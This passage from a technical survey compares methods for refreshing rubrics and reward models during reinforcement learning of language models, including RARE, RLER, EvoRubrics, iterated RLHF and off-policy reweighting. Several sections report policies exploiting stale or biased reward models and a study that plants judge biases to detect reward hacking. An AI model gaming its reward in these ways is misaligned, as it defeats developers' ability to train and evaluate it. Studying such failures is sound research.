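The gains on two other kinds of task were smaller. Compared with a static rubric, scores rose from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 on WritingBench, and from 4.152 to 4.259 out of 5 on a general test called BiGGen Bench. Each comparison used one training run. For the general task, the original criteria were pass or fail while the replacements allowed partial credit, so finer scoring may account for some of the improvement.

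A small experiment with the shared rubrics gives the cleanest evidence that a revision itself helps. At the first revision for each type of video, Tian and colleagues split training into two branches that started from the same policy and trained on the same data in the same order. One branch kept the old rubric and the other used the new one. The branch with the new rubric was ahead by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after 20.

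### Why criteria about flaws did better

A criterion about a flaw gives full marks to scripts without it and fewer marks the worse it gets, while a criterion about a virtue gives full marks to scripts that fully show it. In GRPO, taking 5 points from responses that commit an error has the same effect as giving 5 points to those that avoid it, so the difference between the two kinds of criteria must come from what the rubric-writing model looks for.

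GPT-5.4's replacement criteria gave the eight scripts different scores in 78.2% of cases when it looked for flaws, compared with 67.5% when it looked for virtues. Criteria about flaws also lasted longer. Among criteria that left room for improvement in the first pass through the data, 24.5% of those about flaws were saturated when the policy returned to the request, compared with 34.1% of those about virtues.

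These figures come from separate training runs, so the scripts differed too. But Tian and colleagues also compared both kinds on the same scripts in the version that used both, and the scores on flaws had 19.4% more variance.

They suggest that a criterion about a flaw points the policy to a specific defect and leaves it free to choose the remedy. A simpler reason may also be that GPT-5.4 has to find a flaw in a script before describing it, so at least one script should lose marks. A virtue it notices in the best script may be present in all eight.

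### Criteria that RARE retires too early

A policy can earn full marks on a criterion for eight scripts without having mastered it. Tian and colleagues followed 940 revisions from the first pass through the data, sampled eight new scripts for each request at the end of that pass, and scored them on the old and new criteria. All eight scripts earned full marks on the old criteria in only 56.0% of cases. In the rest, at least one script fell short on a criterion that RARE had already removed. The new criteria left room for improvement in 53.4% of cases.

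Tian and colleagues emphasise that scripts still averaged 94% of full marks on the old criteria, which is reassuring. But the replacement criteria revealed shortcomings in new scripts only somewhat more often than the criteria they replaced, at 43.4% versus 33.7% by the end of training.

RARE can't bring a retired criterion back, whereas RLER's permanent rubric would still penalise a policy that regressed. A developer could combine the two by keeping retired criteria in the rubric. They wouldn't affect the update while they stayed saturated, though the judge would have more criteria to score. Alternatively, RARE could retire a criterion only after it has been saturated on two visits. Larger groups would also help. When Tian and colleagues looked at random subsets of their scores, 13.2% of groups of four appeared saturated although the full group of eight was not.

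### When other teams ran these methods

In RARE's comparison table, two methods that rewrite rubrics scored lower than static rubrics. The adapted version of RLER scored 70.37, compared with 71.98 for a rubric that never changed. Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), an earlier method in which a model analyses scored outputs and merges its refinements into one shared rubric, scored 71.61, compared with 72.81 for its static counterpart.

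Two other papers include similar tests. Ding and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics against their own method, and Guan and colleagues tested a method modelled on RLER. The next table shows these results beside those of the original teams. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Who ran it | Test | Static rubric | Changing rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Original team | Held-out general prompts | 61.0 | 63.2 |
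| OnlineRubrics | Ding and colleagues, 4B model | HealthBench Hard | 15.8 | 5.9 |
| OnlineRubrics | Ding and colleagues, 8B model | HealthBench Hard | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| RLER | Original team | Average of three tests | | Up to 2 points higher |
| RLER | Tian and colleagues | Video scripts | 72.0 | 70.4 |
| RLER-style, GPT-4.1 writes criteria | Guan and colleagues, 8B model | HealthBench | 38.9 | 42.3 |
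| RLER-style, untrained 8B model writes criteria | Guan and colleagues, 8B model | Average of five tests | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| MPO | Tian and colleagues | Video scripts | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| RARE | Original team | Video scripts | 72.0 | 75.8 |

Each competing team had a reason to tune its own method more carefully than the others, and the adaptations weren't exact. RLER mainly benefits from letting its rubric writer read search results, but writing a video script involves no search. Ding and colleagues describe OnlineRubrics as adding to a growing pool of criteria, whereas the published algorithm starts a new list at each step. They also made one extra model call per prompt, where the original compares eight pairs. Their score of 5.9 comes from a single run, and something in that run probably went wrong, because the model scored more than twice as high before reinforcement learning.

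Tian and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because they averaged four runs and used the same data, judge and rubric-writing model for every method. GPT-5.4 both wrote the rubrics and served as the final judge, but this wouldn't obviously favour RARE over the other methods, since it wrote criteria for all of them.

On 2D animation, RLER and MPO seem to have failed because they made the policies worse than the starting model at following the user's request. The starting model scored 86.5 on a metric of how fully a script includes what the user asked for. The static rubrics raised this to 92.6 (shared) and 97.5 (separate), while RLER lowered it to 83.8 and MPO to 78.3. On 3D and stop-motion videos, however, RLER finished slightly ahead of its static counterpart.

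I think the new criteria crowded out the old ones. Tian and colleagues' version of RLER scores each script on the original rubric, up to five criteria from the pool and up to five that GPT-5.4 has just written. If the original rubric has six equally weighted criteria and two are saturated, the other four still affect the update, and up to ten new ones could join them. With all ten, new criteria would make up about 70% of those affecting the update. Under RARE, two replacements would join the same four, so new criteria would make up a third. If the new criteria are less important than the original ones, or more often wrong, they harm RLER's update much more than RARE's.

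A fairer test would have limited RLER to about as many new criteria as RARE. It would show whether selective replacement matters or only the number of new criteria. Until someone runs it, the result is reasonable evidence that a changing rubric can do worse than a static one, but weak evidence about RLER in the setting it was designed for.

Guan and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit also depends on the ability of the model that writes the criteria. When an untrained model of the same size as the policy wrote them, the policy gained only 0.3 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.02 at 14 billion. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the 8-billion-parameter policy gained 3.4 points on HealthBench but nothing on a Chinese medical test.

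### Training the model that writes the rubric

If a small model writes poor criteria, a developer can train it to write better ones. RACE alternates between training the rubric writer and training the policy. EvoRubrics (Ding et al.) and EvoRubric (Guan et al.) train both in the same step. EvoRubrics gives each role its own set of add-on weights on one underlying model, while EvoRubric uses a single policy for both roles. The table shows what each method rewards the rubric writer for.

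| Aim | EvoRubrics | EvoRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the responses | Standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives | Share of valid criteria on which responses differ |
| Stay close to real quality | Similarity to an expert rubric, as rated by a judge | Share of criteria that a frozen copy of the original model accepts as valid |
| Help to improve responses | Gain in the expert-rubric score when the policy revises its answers using the new rubric | |
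| Avoid repetition | Average difference in meaning between criteria | Check against existing criteria, as part of the validity test |
| Agree with other rubrics | | Correlation between the rubric's scores and the average scores from other new rubrics |

*RuACT*'s shuffled criteria showed that the reward for separating responses isn't enough, so both methods also need a way to rule out arbitrary requirements. EvoRubrics uses an expert rubric for this. EvoRubric doesn't have one, so it uses the frozen copy and the agreement between rubrics, although Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

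Ding and colleagues trained on HealthBench and tested on its hardest 1,000 cases. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 20.8 when trained with EvoRubrics and 15.8 when trained with fixed expert rubrics. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 23.0 and 20.5. Each score comes from one run, and training with EvoRubrics took 78% longer than with fixed rubrics.

EvoRubrics also tests the smaller model with parts of the rubric writer's reward removed. On a score adjusted for the points available in each case, the full method got 36.6 and the reduced versions got between 29.1 and 34.5. All of them beat the fixed expert rubrics, which got 27.8, and one of them didn't train the rubric writer. The rubric writer sees only the question, not any responses, so without training it can't adapt to the policy's progress. Some of the gain over expert rubrics must therefore have another cause. One possible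 cause is that EvoRubrics averages each response's score over four separate rubrics, which reduces noise.

Without expert rubrics, EvoRubrics still scored 18.9 on the hard HealthBench cases. On a second medical test it scored 11.3, which was no better than fixed expert rubrics and below the untrained model's 15.1.

Guan and colleagues ran each experiment three times. With an 8-billion-parameter model, EvoRubric averaged 56.3 on five tests of medicine, writing and science, compared with 52.9 for static rubrics that the same model had written before training. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 61.1 and 59.1. When training started from expert rubrics instead, the smaller model scored 44.6 on HealthBench with EvoRubric and 41.8 with the expert rubrics alone.

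They also removed one component at a time from the smaller model's medical training.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Static rubric | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| Full EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| No direct training of the rubric writer | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| No reward for separating responses | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| No reward for agreement between rubrics | 40.8 | 50.2 |
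| No memory of earlier criteria | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| No validity check | 43.1 | 47.8 |

On HealthBench, removing the reward for separating responses eliminated the entire advantage over a static rubric. Removing the validity check lowered the score by only 2 points, so a developer who looked at that test alone might have dropped the check to save money. But on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical test, removing the check left the model worse than it had been before training. Without the check, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12% after the first of four passes through the data to 39%. With it, the share rose from 1% to 5%, so the check slowed the build-up of invalid criteria but did not stop it.

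## Retraining the reward model on new outputs

To change a reward model's standard, a developer has to retrain it, because it has no written criteria to edit. The developer can train it on new comparisons or on the old ones weighted differently.

### Why a reward model goes stale

From pairs that labellers have compared, a reward model learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts the labeller's choice:

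$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

This procedure does little to determine the scores of responses unlike those in the pairs. The pairs usually come from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, which then pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. The reward models' scores agreed early on, but later the one used for training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy had found outputs that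 this model overrated. Both halves came from the same source, so this test misses errors the two reward models share.

Reward models also become less accurate when both responses in a pair are good. Bai and colleagues give three possible reasons: sophisticated responses may take more skill to tell apart, the data contain few of them, and two good responses tend to be close in quality. Collecting new comparisons fixes only the shortage of data. It therefore helps to separate *coverage* (whether the comparisons include outputs like the current ones) from *competence* (whether the labellers can tell which of those outputs is better).

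### One round of retraining

Developers call the repeated version of this process iterated RLHF, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A typical round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Labellers choose the better response in each pair.
3. The developer combines the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the combined data.
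5. The developer picks a policy to start from, such as the latest one or the original, and trains it against the new reward model.

The scores of successive reward models are not directly comparable. A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A policy whose average score falls from 2.1 under the old model to 1.7 under the new one may still have improved. To compare reward models, Bai and colleagues shifted each one's scores so that all had the same average on one set of test responses. Developers can also compare how often each model agrees with labellers.

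### Early practice at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, each time mixing the new comparisons with the existing ones. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, so they collected responses from several versions of the policy at once.

They then tested their final reward model on comparisons from each stage of the project.

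| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons collected | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several responses (usually 16), chosen by an earlier reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies updated weekly | 22,000 | 67% |

The final reward model had trained on data from all three sources, yet it was least accurate on the best outputs. Smaller score differences within pairs could explain the whole decline. By the formula above, accuracy falls from 74% to 67% if the typical gap between two scores shrinks from 1.05 to 0.71.

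To test whether the newer data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings. One used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the first source, and the other used a reward model trained on about 15,000 from each source. The two datasets were about the same size, so having more data doesn't explain why crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of weekly updates, because the mixture also included the best-of-16 responses. Bai and colleagues also say that the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the newer labels may have been more accurate.

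*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Before each new version, Meta gathered comparisons of responses from the latest one, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar outputs.

Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch as a test set. The reward models' accuracy generally rose with their size and the amount of data, and had not levelled off by the end. Meta also checked its reward models by scoring the policies with a more general one trained on public data. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and Meta's researchers thought the regular updates might have helped. However, Meta's chat model beat ChatGPT by a wider margin when Meta's reward models judged the outputs than when GPT-4 did.

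To compare versions directly, Meta included responses from the old and new policies in the next batch. Labellers then compared the two on new prompts as part of their ordinary work.

Meta also found that training only on recent responses can make a model worse at some tasks. Up to version 3, it trained each policy only on the best responses from the previous version, and version 3 became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then trained later versions on the best responses from all earlier versions. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

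### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) varied one part of the process at a time in a simulation, which neither company did. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers, and its scores counted as the true reward. The learned reward models had only 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each of four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

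Wolf and colleagues varied three choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only; all rounds combined; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward | Newest reward model; average of all models' scores; lowest of their scores; one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting policy | The original; the latest; a blend of the two |

In the first round, the true reward rose and then collapsed to below zero as the policy moved away from the original. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original kept a positive true reward even when they had moved just as far. The gap between learned and true reward also shrank from round to round when Wolf and colleagues combined all the comparisons.

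Combining all the comparisons gave the highest true reward, but by the fourth round it also used four times as much data. Training on only the newest comparisons gives better evidence that fresh outputs help, because it used the same amount of data in every round and still did much better in the fourth than in the first.

Improvement slowed after about three rounds, possibly in part because the reward models were small. Those with 160 million parameters consistently did better than those with 70 million. Averaging the scores of several reward models helped little at the smaller size, but at the larger size, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the result from combining all the data.

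A small gap between average scores can hide larger differences on the best outputs, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and true rewards. In every round, the two distributions grew further apart again once the policy moved well beyond the outputs in the training comparisons. *Chasing the Tail* found that errors about the best outputs do the most harm, so even the later reward models could mislead a policy that trained for long enough.

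### Why restarting from the original policy was safest

A new reward model doesn't undo what a policy learned from the old one. In the simulation, policies that always continued from the latest version exploited the reward model again in the second round, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original improved every round, even when their reward models also trained on a fixed-size sample of comparisons.

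Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety. If a policy gives nearly the same bad answer every time, even an accurate reward model has no better answer to reward. Restarting from the original policy restores the variety and removes the bad behavior, but the policy then has to relearn the useful behavior it had gained.

Blending policies is a compromise. The developer averages the parameters of the last round's starting policy and its final policy:

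$$\theta_{\text{next start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{last start}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{last final}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a policy's parameters, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the last round's change to keep. Blended policies improved steadily on average, but those that had badly exploited an early reward model still didn't recover. Wolf and colleagues suggest blending might eventually match or beat restarting, especially with larger reward models.

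### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) examines how much a developer could gain by retraining the reward model on existing labels. It shows that ordinary reward modelling can fail even with unlimited comparisons from the original policy.

Suppose readers prefer longer answers up to 300 words, but shorter ones beyond that length. A simple reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The original policy usually writes 100 to 300 words, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Training the policy with this reward model then lengthens its answers until most exceed 300 words, where the rule is wrong. More comparisons of the original policy's answers, however many, would teach the reward model the same rule.

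Statisticians call such an estimate *inconsistent*, because it doesn't approach the right answer as the data grow. Here the right answer is the reward model that best predicts preferences about the current policy's outputs. The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to match human preferences exactly. If it could match them, with unlimited data it would also learn the correct scores for long answers, since the original policy occasionally writes some.

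Ackermann and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. The reward model then minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\theta(a_j)-r_\theta(b_j))}},\qquad w_j=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_j)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b_j)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_j)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b_j)}$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the reward model's parameters, $a_j$ is the preferred response in pair $j$, $b_j$ is the rejected one, and $\pi$ is the probability that a policy writes a response to that prompt. Setting every weight $w_j$ to 1 gives the ordinary loss. If the current policy is four times as likely as the old one to write $a_j$ and half as likely to write $b_j$, the pair counts double. The labeller's choice doesn't affect the weight, because a preference between two given texts is the same whichever policy wrote them.

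In the invented example, the old policy's few answers above 300 words would get large weights. The reward model would learn that shorter is better in that range, but from very few comparisons. In Ackermann and colleagues' error bound, the main sampling term is proportional to the largest weight divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times greater, keeping that term the same takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

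For long texts, the raw weights are too extreme to use. If the current policy is 10% more likely to write each word in a pair of 100-word responses, the pair's weight is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised their weights to the power 0.001, which turns 190 million into 1.02. This makes training more stable but removes most of the theoretical correction.

The full method still did well on a summarisation task, where a model with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. A larger reward model both supplied the original labels and judged these results. The method improved on ordinary training for every model Ackermann and colleagues tried on summaries, and by smaller margins on a chat task.

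Besides retraining the reward model, Ackermann and colleagues changed the penalty that usually keeps the policy near the original. After each retraining, they measured the penalty from the latest policy instead. They tested these changes separately in single runs on the summarisation task.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, with the penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
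| Full method, reward model reweighted once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model reweighted twice | 71.7% |

Moving the penalty gave about two-thirds of the total gain without any change to the reward model. The reweighted reward models probably account for some of the rest. But when Ackermann and colleagues repeated their main experiment with three random seeds, results varied by about two to three points, so a 4.2-point difference between single runs is weak evidence.

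Reweighting only changes how much each old comparison counts, so it can't supply information about kinds of answers the old policy almost never wrote. Developers often need that information once the policy has far surpassed its old outputs, and new labels can supply it if they are accurate. Ackermann and colleagues also tested an earlier method that gives the current policy's new outputs synthetic labels instead of human ones. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons, including both on summaries (57.1% against 62.9%, and 72.8% against 80.5%). They had to write their own version of the method, but the result suggests that new outputs without reliable labels can do harm.

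### Updating the reward model continuously

If fresh comparisons help, more frequent updates should help more, but the compute required rises quickly if every round retrains from scratch on all the data collected so far. With 200,000 comparisons and a new round after every 64, a developer would run 3,125 rounds and process nearly 4.9 million batches, compared with 3,125 if each batch were used only once.

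Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, avoided this by making a small update to both models after each batch of 64 comparisons. They tested four methods on a policy with 9 billion parameters:

- *Offline training* takes all its comparisons from the original policy.
- *Periodic training* collects new comparisons after every 25,600, then retrains both models from their original parameters on all the data so far.
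- *Online training* updates both models after every batch, without starting again.
- *Information-directed exploration* also updates after every batch, but chooses the pairs from which it expects to learn most.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training. Information-directed exploration did best, matching offline training on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both continuous updates and careful choice of pairs, so it overstates the effect of the updates alone. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold reduction at a million comparisons. To get that figure, they extrapolated the offline training curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they used.

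The method samples 16 responses and uses 100 small networks to predict the winner of each possible pair. It sends the labeller the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a question about whether a text was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

Online training also needed a change to the policy update. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Their update normally pushes the preferred response up as hard as it pushes the other one down. If the reward model gives the first response an 80% chance of winning, for example, the two signals are +0.3 and −0.3. Adding a small constant to both signals prevented the collapse. A constant of 0.05, for instance, changes them to +0.35 and −0.25, so the update encourages good responses more than it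 discourages bad ones.

The success of online training seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' finding that a policy shouldn't continue from its latest version. How often the reward model is corrected may explain the difference. Wolf and colleagues trained their policies for 6,000 steps against each reward model, long enough for the policies to learn its mistakes thoroughly. In online training, new labels arrive after every batch and can correct a mistake before the policy has trained on it for long. The models used in online training were also much larger, which may have made them harder to exploit.

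The labeller in these experiments was also a model. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both to choose between responses and to measure the final win rates. It made some random choices, as people do, but any consistent bias it had would have counted as correct.

### Using tasks with checkable answers

Some tasks don't need a labeller because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code. These checks work the same way however good the policy becomes. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI used such tasks to keep a judge up to date.

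Kimi K2 acts as its own judge, or *critic*, on tasks such as creative writing. It compares its responses in pairs using several rubrics, some of which Moonshot wrote to prevent reward hacking. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the critic on a mix of open-source and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it continuously updated the critic with the current policy's results on tasks with checkable answers. According to Kimi's announcement, the aim was to keep improving the critic's accuracy on the latest policy's outputs.

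These updates give the critic current examples with reliable labels, so they address both coverage and competence on checkable tasks. The benefit is less certain on other tasks. A critic that has learned to notice gaps in a proof may also notice gaps in a policy report, but it won't necessarily judge poems better. Moonshot reports improvements in creative writing and other areas but credits them to its whole alignment process, so they don't show how much the critic updates contributed. The critic and the policy are also the same model, which can create a feedback loop.

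*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also ties a critic to outside results, here for agents in simulated environments. The critic writes advice instead of giving rewards, and is instructed to base that advice strictly on the task's official score.

### When labellers can't rank the new outputs

Even with models much weaker than today's, annotators found it harder to choose between responses as the models improved, according to a summary of the *Llama 2* paper by the blogger habanoz. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs in which they called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs in which they called the difference negligible or were unsure.

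Meta argued that accuracy on the clear pairs matters most. When two responses really are almost equally good, choosing the worse one does little harm. But labellers may miss a large difference, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise excellent medical answer.

More labels can make up for random mistakes, though the number needed grows quickly as labellers become less accurate. The next table shows how many labels are needed for the better response's expected share of the votes to be two standard errors above an even split, if labellers judge independently.

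| Labels that favour the better response | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 12 |
| 60% | 96 |
| 55% | 396 |
| 52% | About 2,500 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| Below 50% | More labels make the wrong answer look more certain |

The case in the last row is a real possibility. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward honesty but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links, even when the links didn't work. Retraining on more of those choices would teach a reward model to give higher scores to responses with dead links, and the new model would agree with its labellers more than the old one did.

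A reward model may favor a worse answer because it hasn't trained on similar ones or because the people comparing answers miss the mistakes, and it can be hard to tell which. In one of Bai and colleagues' test cases, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know. The other is a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The test counts the first as better, but their reward models scored the second much higher. Bai and colleagues point out that a person wrote the second answer and that the reward models had trained only on answers written by models, so the cause may have been a lack of similar training data. But new comparisons of such answers would help only if crowdworkers noticed the mistakes.

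Retraining can fix poor coverage, but it can't give labellers an ability they lack. The simulations by Wolf, Ackermann, Asghari and their colleagues couldn't reveal this limit, because the same model supplied the labels and served as the standard of quality.

A developer can look for the limit by hiding pairs with known answers among the new comparisons, much as ETS hides validity responses among live scripts. One such pair could be a strong medical answer and a copy with the wrong dose. If labellers choose correctly and the reward model doesn't, more comparisons of that kind should help. If the labellers choose wrongly too, they need specialist knowledge or better tools. Asghari and colleagues expect responses to become too complex for people to compare unaided. They suggest that an AI explain why one response is better and a person check the explanation.

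## How refreshed anchors drift toward what the policy already produces

A developer refreshes an anchor because the policy's outputs have changed, and usually builds the new anchor from those outputs. The policy's outputs therefore have some influence on the standard it is trained against, and training can strengthen any habit the new anchor rewards. Several ordinary design choices can start this loop.

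### Keeping the criteria that divide the outputs most

RLER ranks the criteria in its changing pool by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top five for each question. It prompts GPT-4.1 for a title and description of each new criterion but not a weight, so which criteria stay depends only on the spread of their scores.

The spread in scores on a yes-or-no criterion is largest when half the reports meet it, regardless of how important the criterion is.

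| Criterion | Reports that meet it | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of a fatal drug interaction | 7 of 8 | 0.33 |
| Explains how the drug works | 6 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Opens with a summary | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |

The summary criterion ranks above the warning criterion. A criterion so vague that the judge's verdicts amounted to coin tosses would also have a 93% chance of ranking above the warning, because its spread would be wider.

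The ranking also changes as the policy learns. Once seven of eight reports open with a summary, that criterion drops down the list, and one that the policy still meets inconsistently takes its place. Ranking criteria by inconsistency is a sensible way to find a training signal, but it is a poor basis for deciding what good work is.

RLER has two protections. It exempts its permanent rubric from the ranking, and it instructs GPT-4.1 to look for differences between high-quality and low-quality answers. The second depends on GPT-4.1 correctly judging which answers are better. A developer could also give every criterion a weight and rank by weight times spread. With a weight of 1.0 for the warning and 0.3 for the summary, the warning would score 0.33 and the summary 0.15. Weighting wouldn't catch criteria that sound important but get random verdicts, so the developer would still need to test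 new criteria on pairs of answers where the better one is already known.

### Writing criteria only from the outputs at hand

OnlineRubrics has o3-mini base every criterion on the responses it compares, so o3-mini is unlikely to add a requirement that all of them miss. RLER's instructions also exclude criteria that apply equally to all the responses.

At first this does no harm, because a criterion that every response fails cancels out of the advantages. The harm comes later, when the policy occasionally meets the criterion. Suppose 1% of its answers mention a test that the patient needs. About 8% of groups of eight will contain such an answer, and a permanent criterion would reward it every time. Under OnlineRubrics, o3-mini would have to identify the mention among many other differences and rate it as important. It would have to do so again on the next visit to the prompt, because the list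 of new criteria starts empty each time. Differences in layout or tone appear in almost every group, so they have many more chances to become criteria.

A policy may be able to do much better work than its ordinary outputs suggest. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Before training, the model earned about 25% of the available rubric points without the rubric in its instructions and 75% with it. After 450 steps of training with a weak judge, its answers without the rubric earned only 36%. A model writing criteria from these ordinary answers would have had few examples of the other things the rubric rewards, although the policy could produce many of them when given the rubric.

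Outside information is the natural remedy for this drift. Shao and colleagues compared criteria written with and without search results. Of the criteria a model wrote from memory, 22% stated a specific fact, compared with 56% of RLER's permanent criteria and 52% of its changing ones. A model with access to search rated the factual accuracy of these statements at 94% for the criteria written from memory, 97% for the permanent criteria and 100% for the changing ones. But the changing criteria draw on the policy's own searches, so they miss any document those searches don't find. The permanent criteria are partly protected from this because they come from a separate search before training.

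OnlineRubrics could also take its control responses from a different model or an expert, since an earlier version of the same policy probably has many of the same omissions as the current one. Letting o3-mini use its own knowledge would be riskier, because it could invent requirements.

### Training the rubric writer to keep an old ranking

RACE trains its rubric writer on pairs of responses that an earlier rubric failed to separate clearly. For each pair, it stores which response scored higher and by how much. The reward for a new rubric is

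$$S=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two scores under the old rubric and $m_{\text{new}}$ is the gap under the new one. The new gap is negative if the order has reversed, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose the old rubric gave 0.92 to a long medical answer with a wrong dose and 0.90 to a shorter, correct one. The table shows what three possible new rubrics would earn.

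| New rubric | Score of the wrong answer | Score of the correct answer | Gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more credit for length | 0.97 | 0.90 | +0.07 | +1.0 |
| Hardly differs from the old one | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 | +0.4 |
| Checks the dose | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.25 | −1.0 |

The only rubric that catches the mistake gets the lowest possible reward. RACE enlarges old mistakes where the gap was small, which is where the old ranking was probably least reliable. Where the old gap was 0.05 or more, a rubric can earn the full reward by keeping it the same size.

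If the old scores are equal, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better. Ties may be common among the stored pairs, since almost a quarter of groups in RACE's run had no spread. An arbitrary order adds noise, but it shouldn't teach the rubric writer a consistent preference, because the writer's only input is the prompt, which doesn't show which response the rule will pick.

A consistent bias in the judge is more dangerous. If RACE's small judge is slightly biased toward long answers, the longer response in a pair will usually be stored as the winner. The rubric writer can then get a higher reward by favoring length on every topic.

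Chen and colleagues report some evidence that the old rankings were good enough to be useful. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, RACE's finished rubrics scored 4.3 points higher than EvoLM's on JudgeBench and 2.3 points higher on RewardBench 2. But RACE and EvoLM differ in several ways, and the stored pairs were not ranked independently in any run. A developer could ask a stronger judge to compare each pair without the rubric, then discard the pairs where its ranking differs from the stored order.

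### Judges that favour outputs like their own

Language models often rate their own writing more highly than people or other models do. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models preferred their own summaries even when human readers thought the alternatives were equally good. Fine-tuning a model to better recognise its own text also strengthened this preference.

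A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined this with mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers could be checked. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right, but they still tended to favour their own answers when they were wrong. A measure of bias therefore has to separate justified preferences from unjustified ones, which is hard for a film script or a research report.

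If the judge gives every response in a group the same bonus for a familiar style, GRPO cancels it. The bias still matters if some responses are more typical of that style than others. It matters most when a developer compares different models, for example to choose a new exemplar or reference answer. A judge that favours the policy's style could then lead the developer to choose an anchor with the policy's habits.

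A judge built from the same model may also miss the mistakes that the policy makes. In ordinary training, this is hard to separate from the judge's other biases, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge known biases. Because they knew what the policy could exploit, they could identify when exploitation began. They distinguish how easily a policy can discover a bias from how much reward it can gain by exploiting it. A bias toward an unusual phrase might offer a lot of reward but remain harmless as long as the policy doesn't write the phrase.

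### DR Tulu's training with its own starting model

DR Tulu improved even when its own starting model, Qwen3-8B, wrote and applied the changing criteria, so a shared judge does not always lead to rapid drift. The next table shows this result on four tests of research reports: SQAv2 on scientific literature, HealthBench on medicine, ResearchQA on academic questions and DeepResearchBench on general topics.

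| Training stage | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
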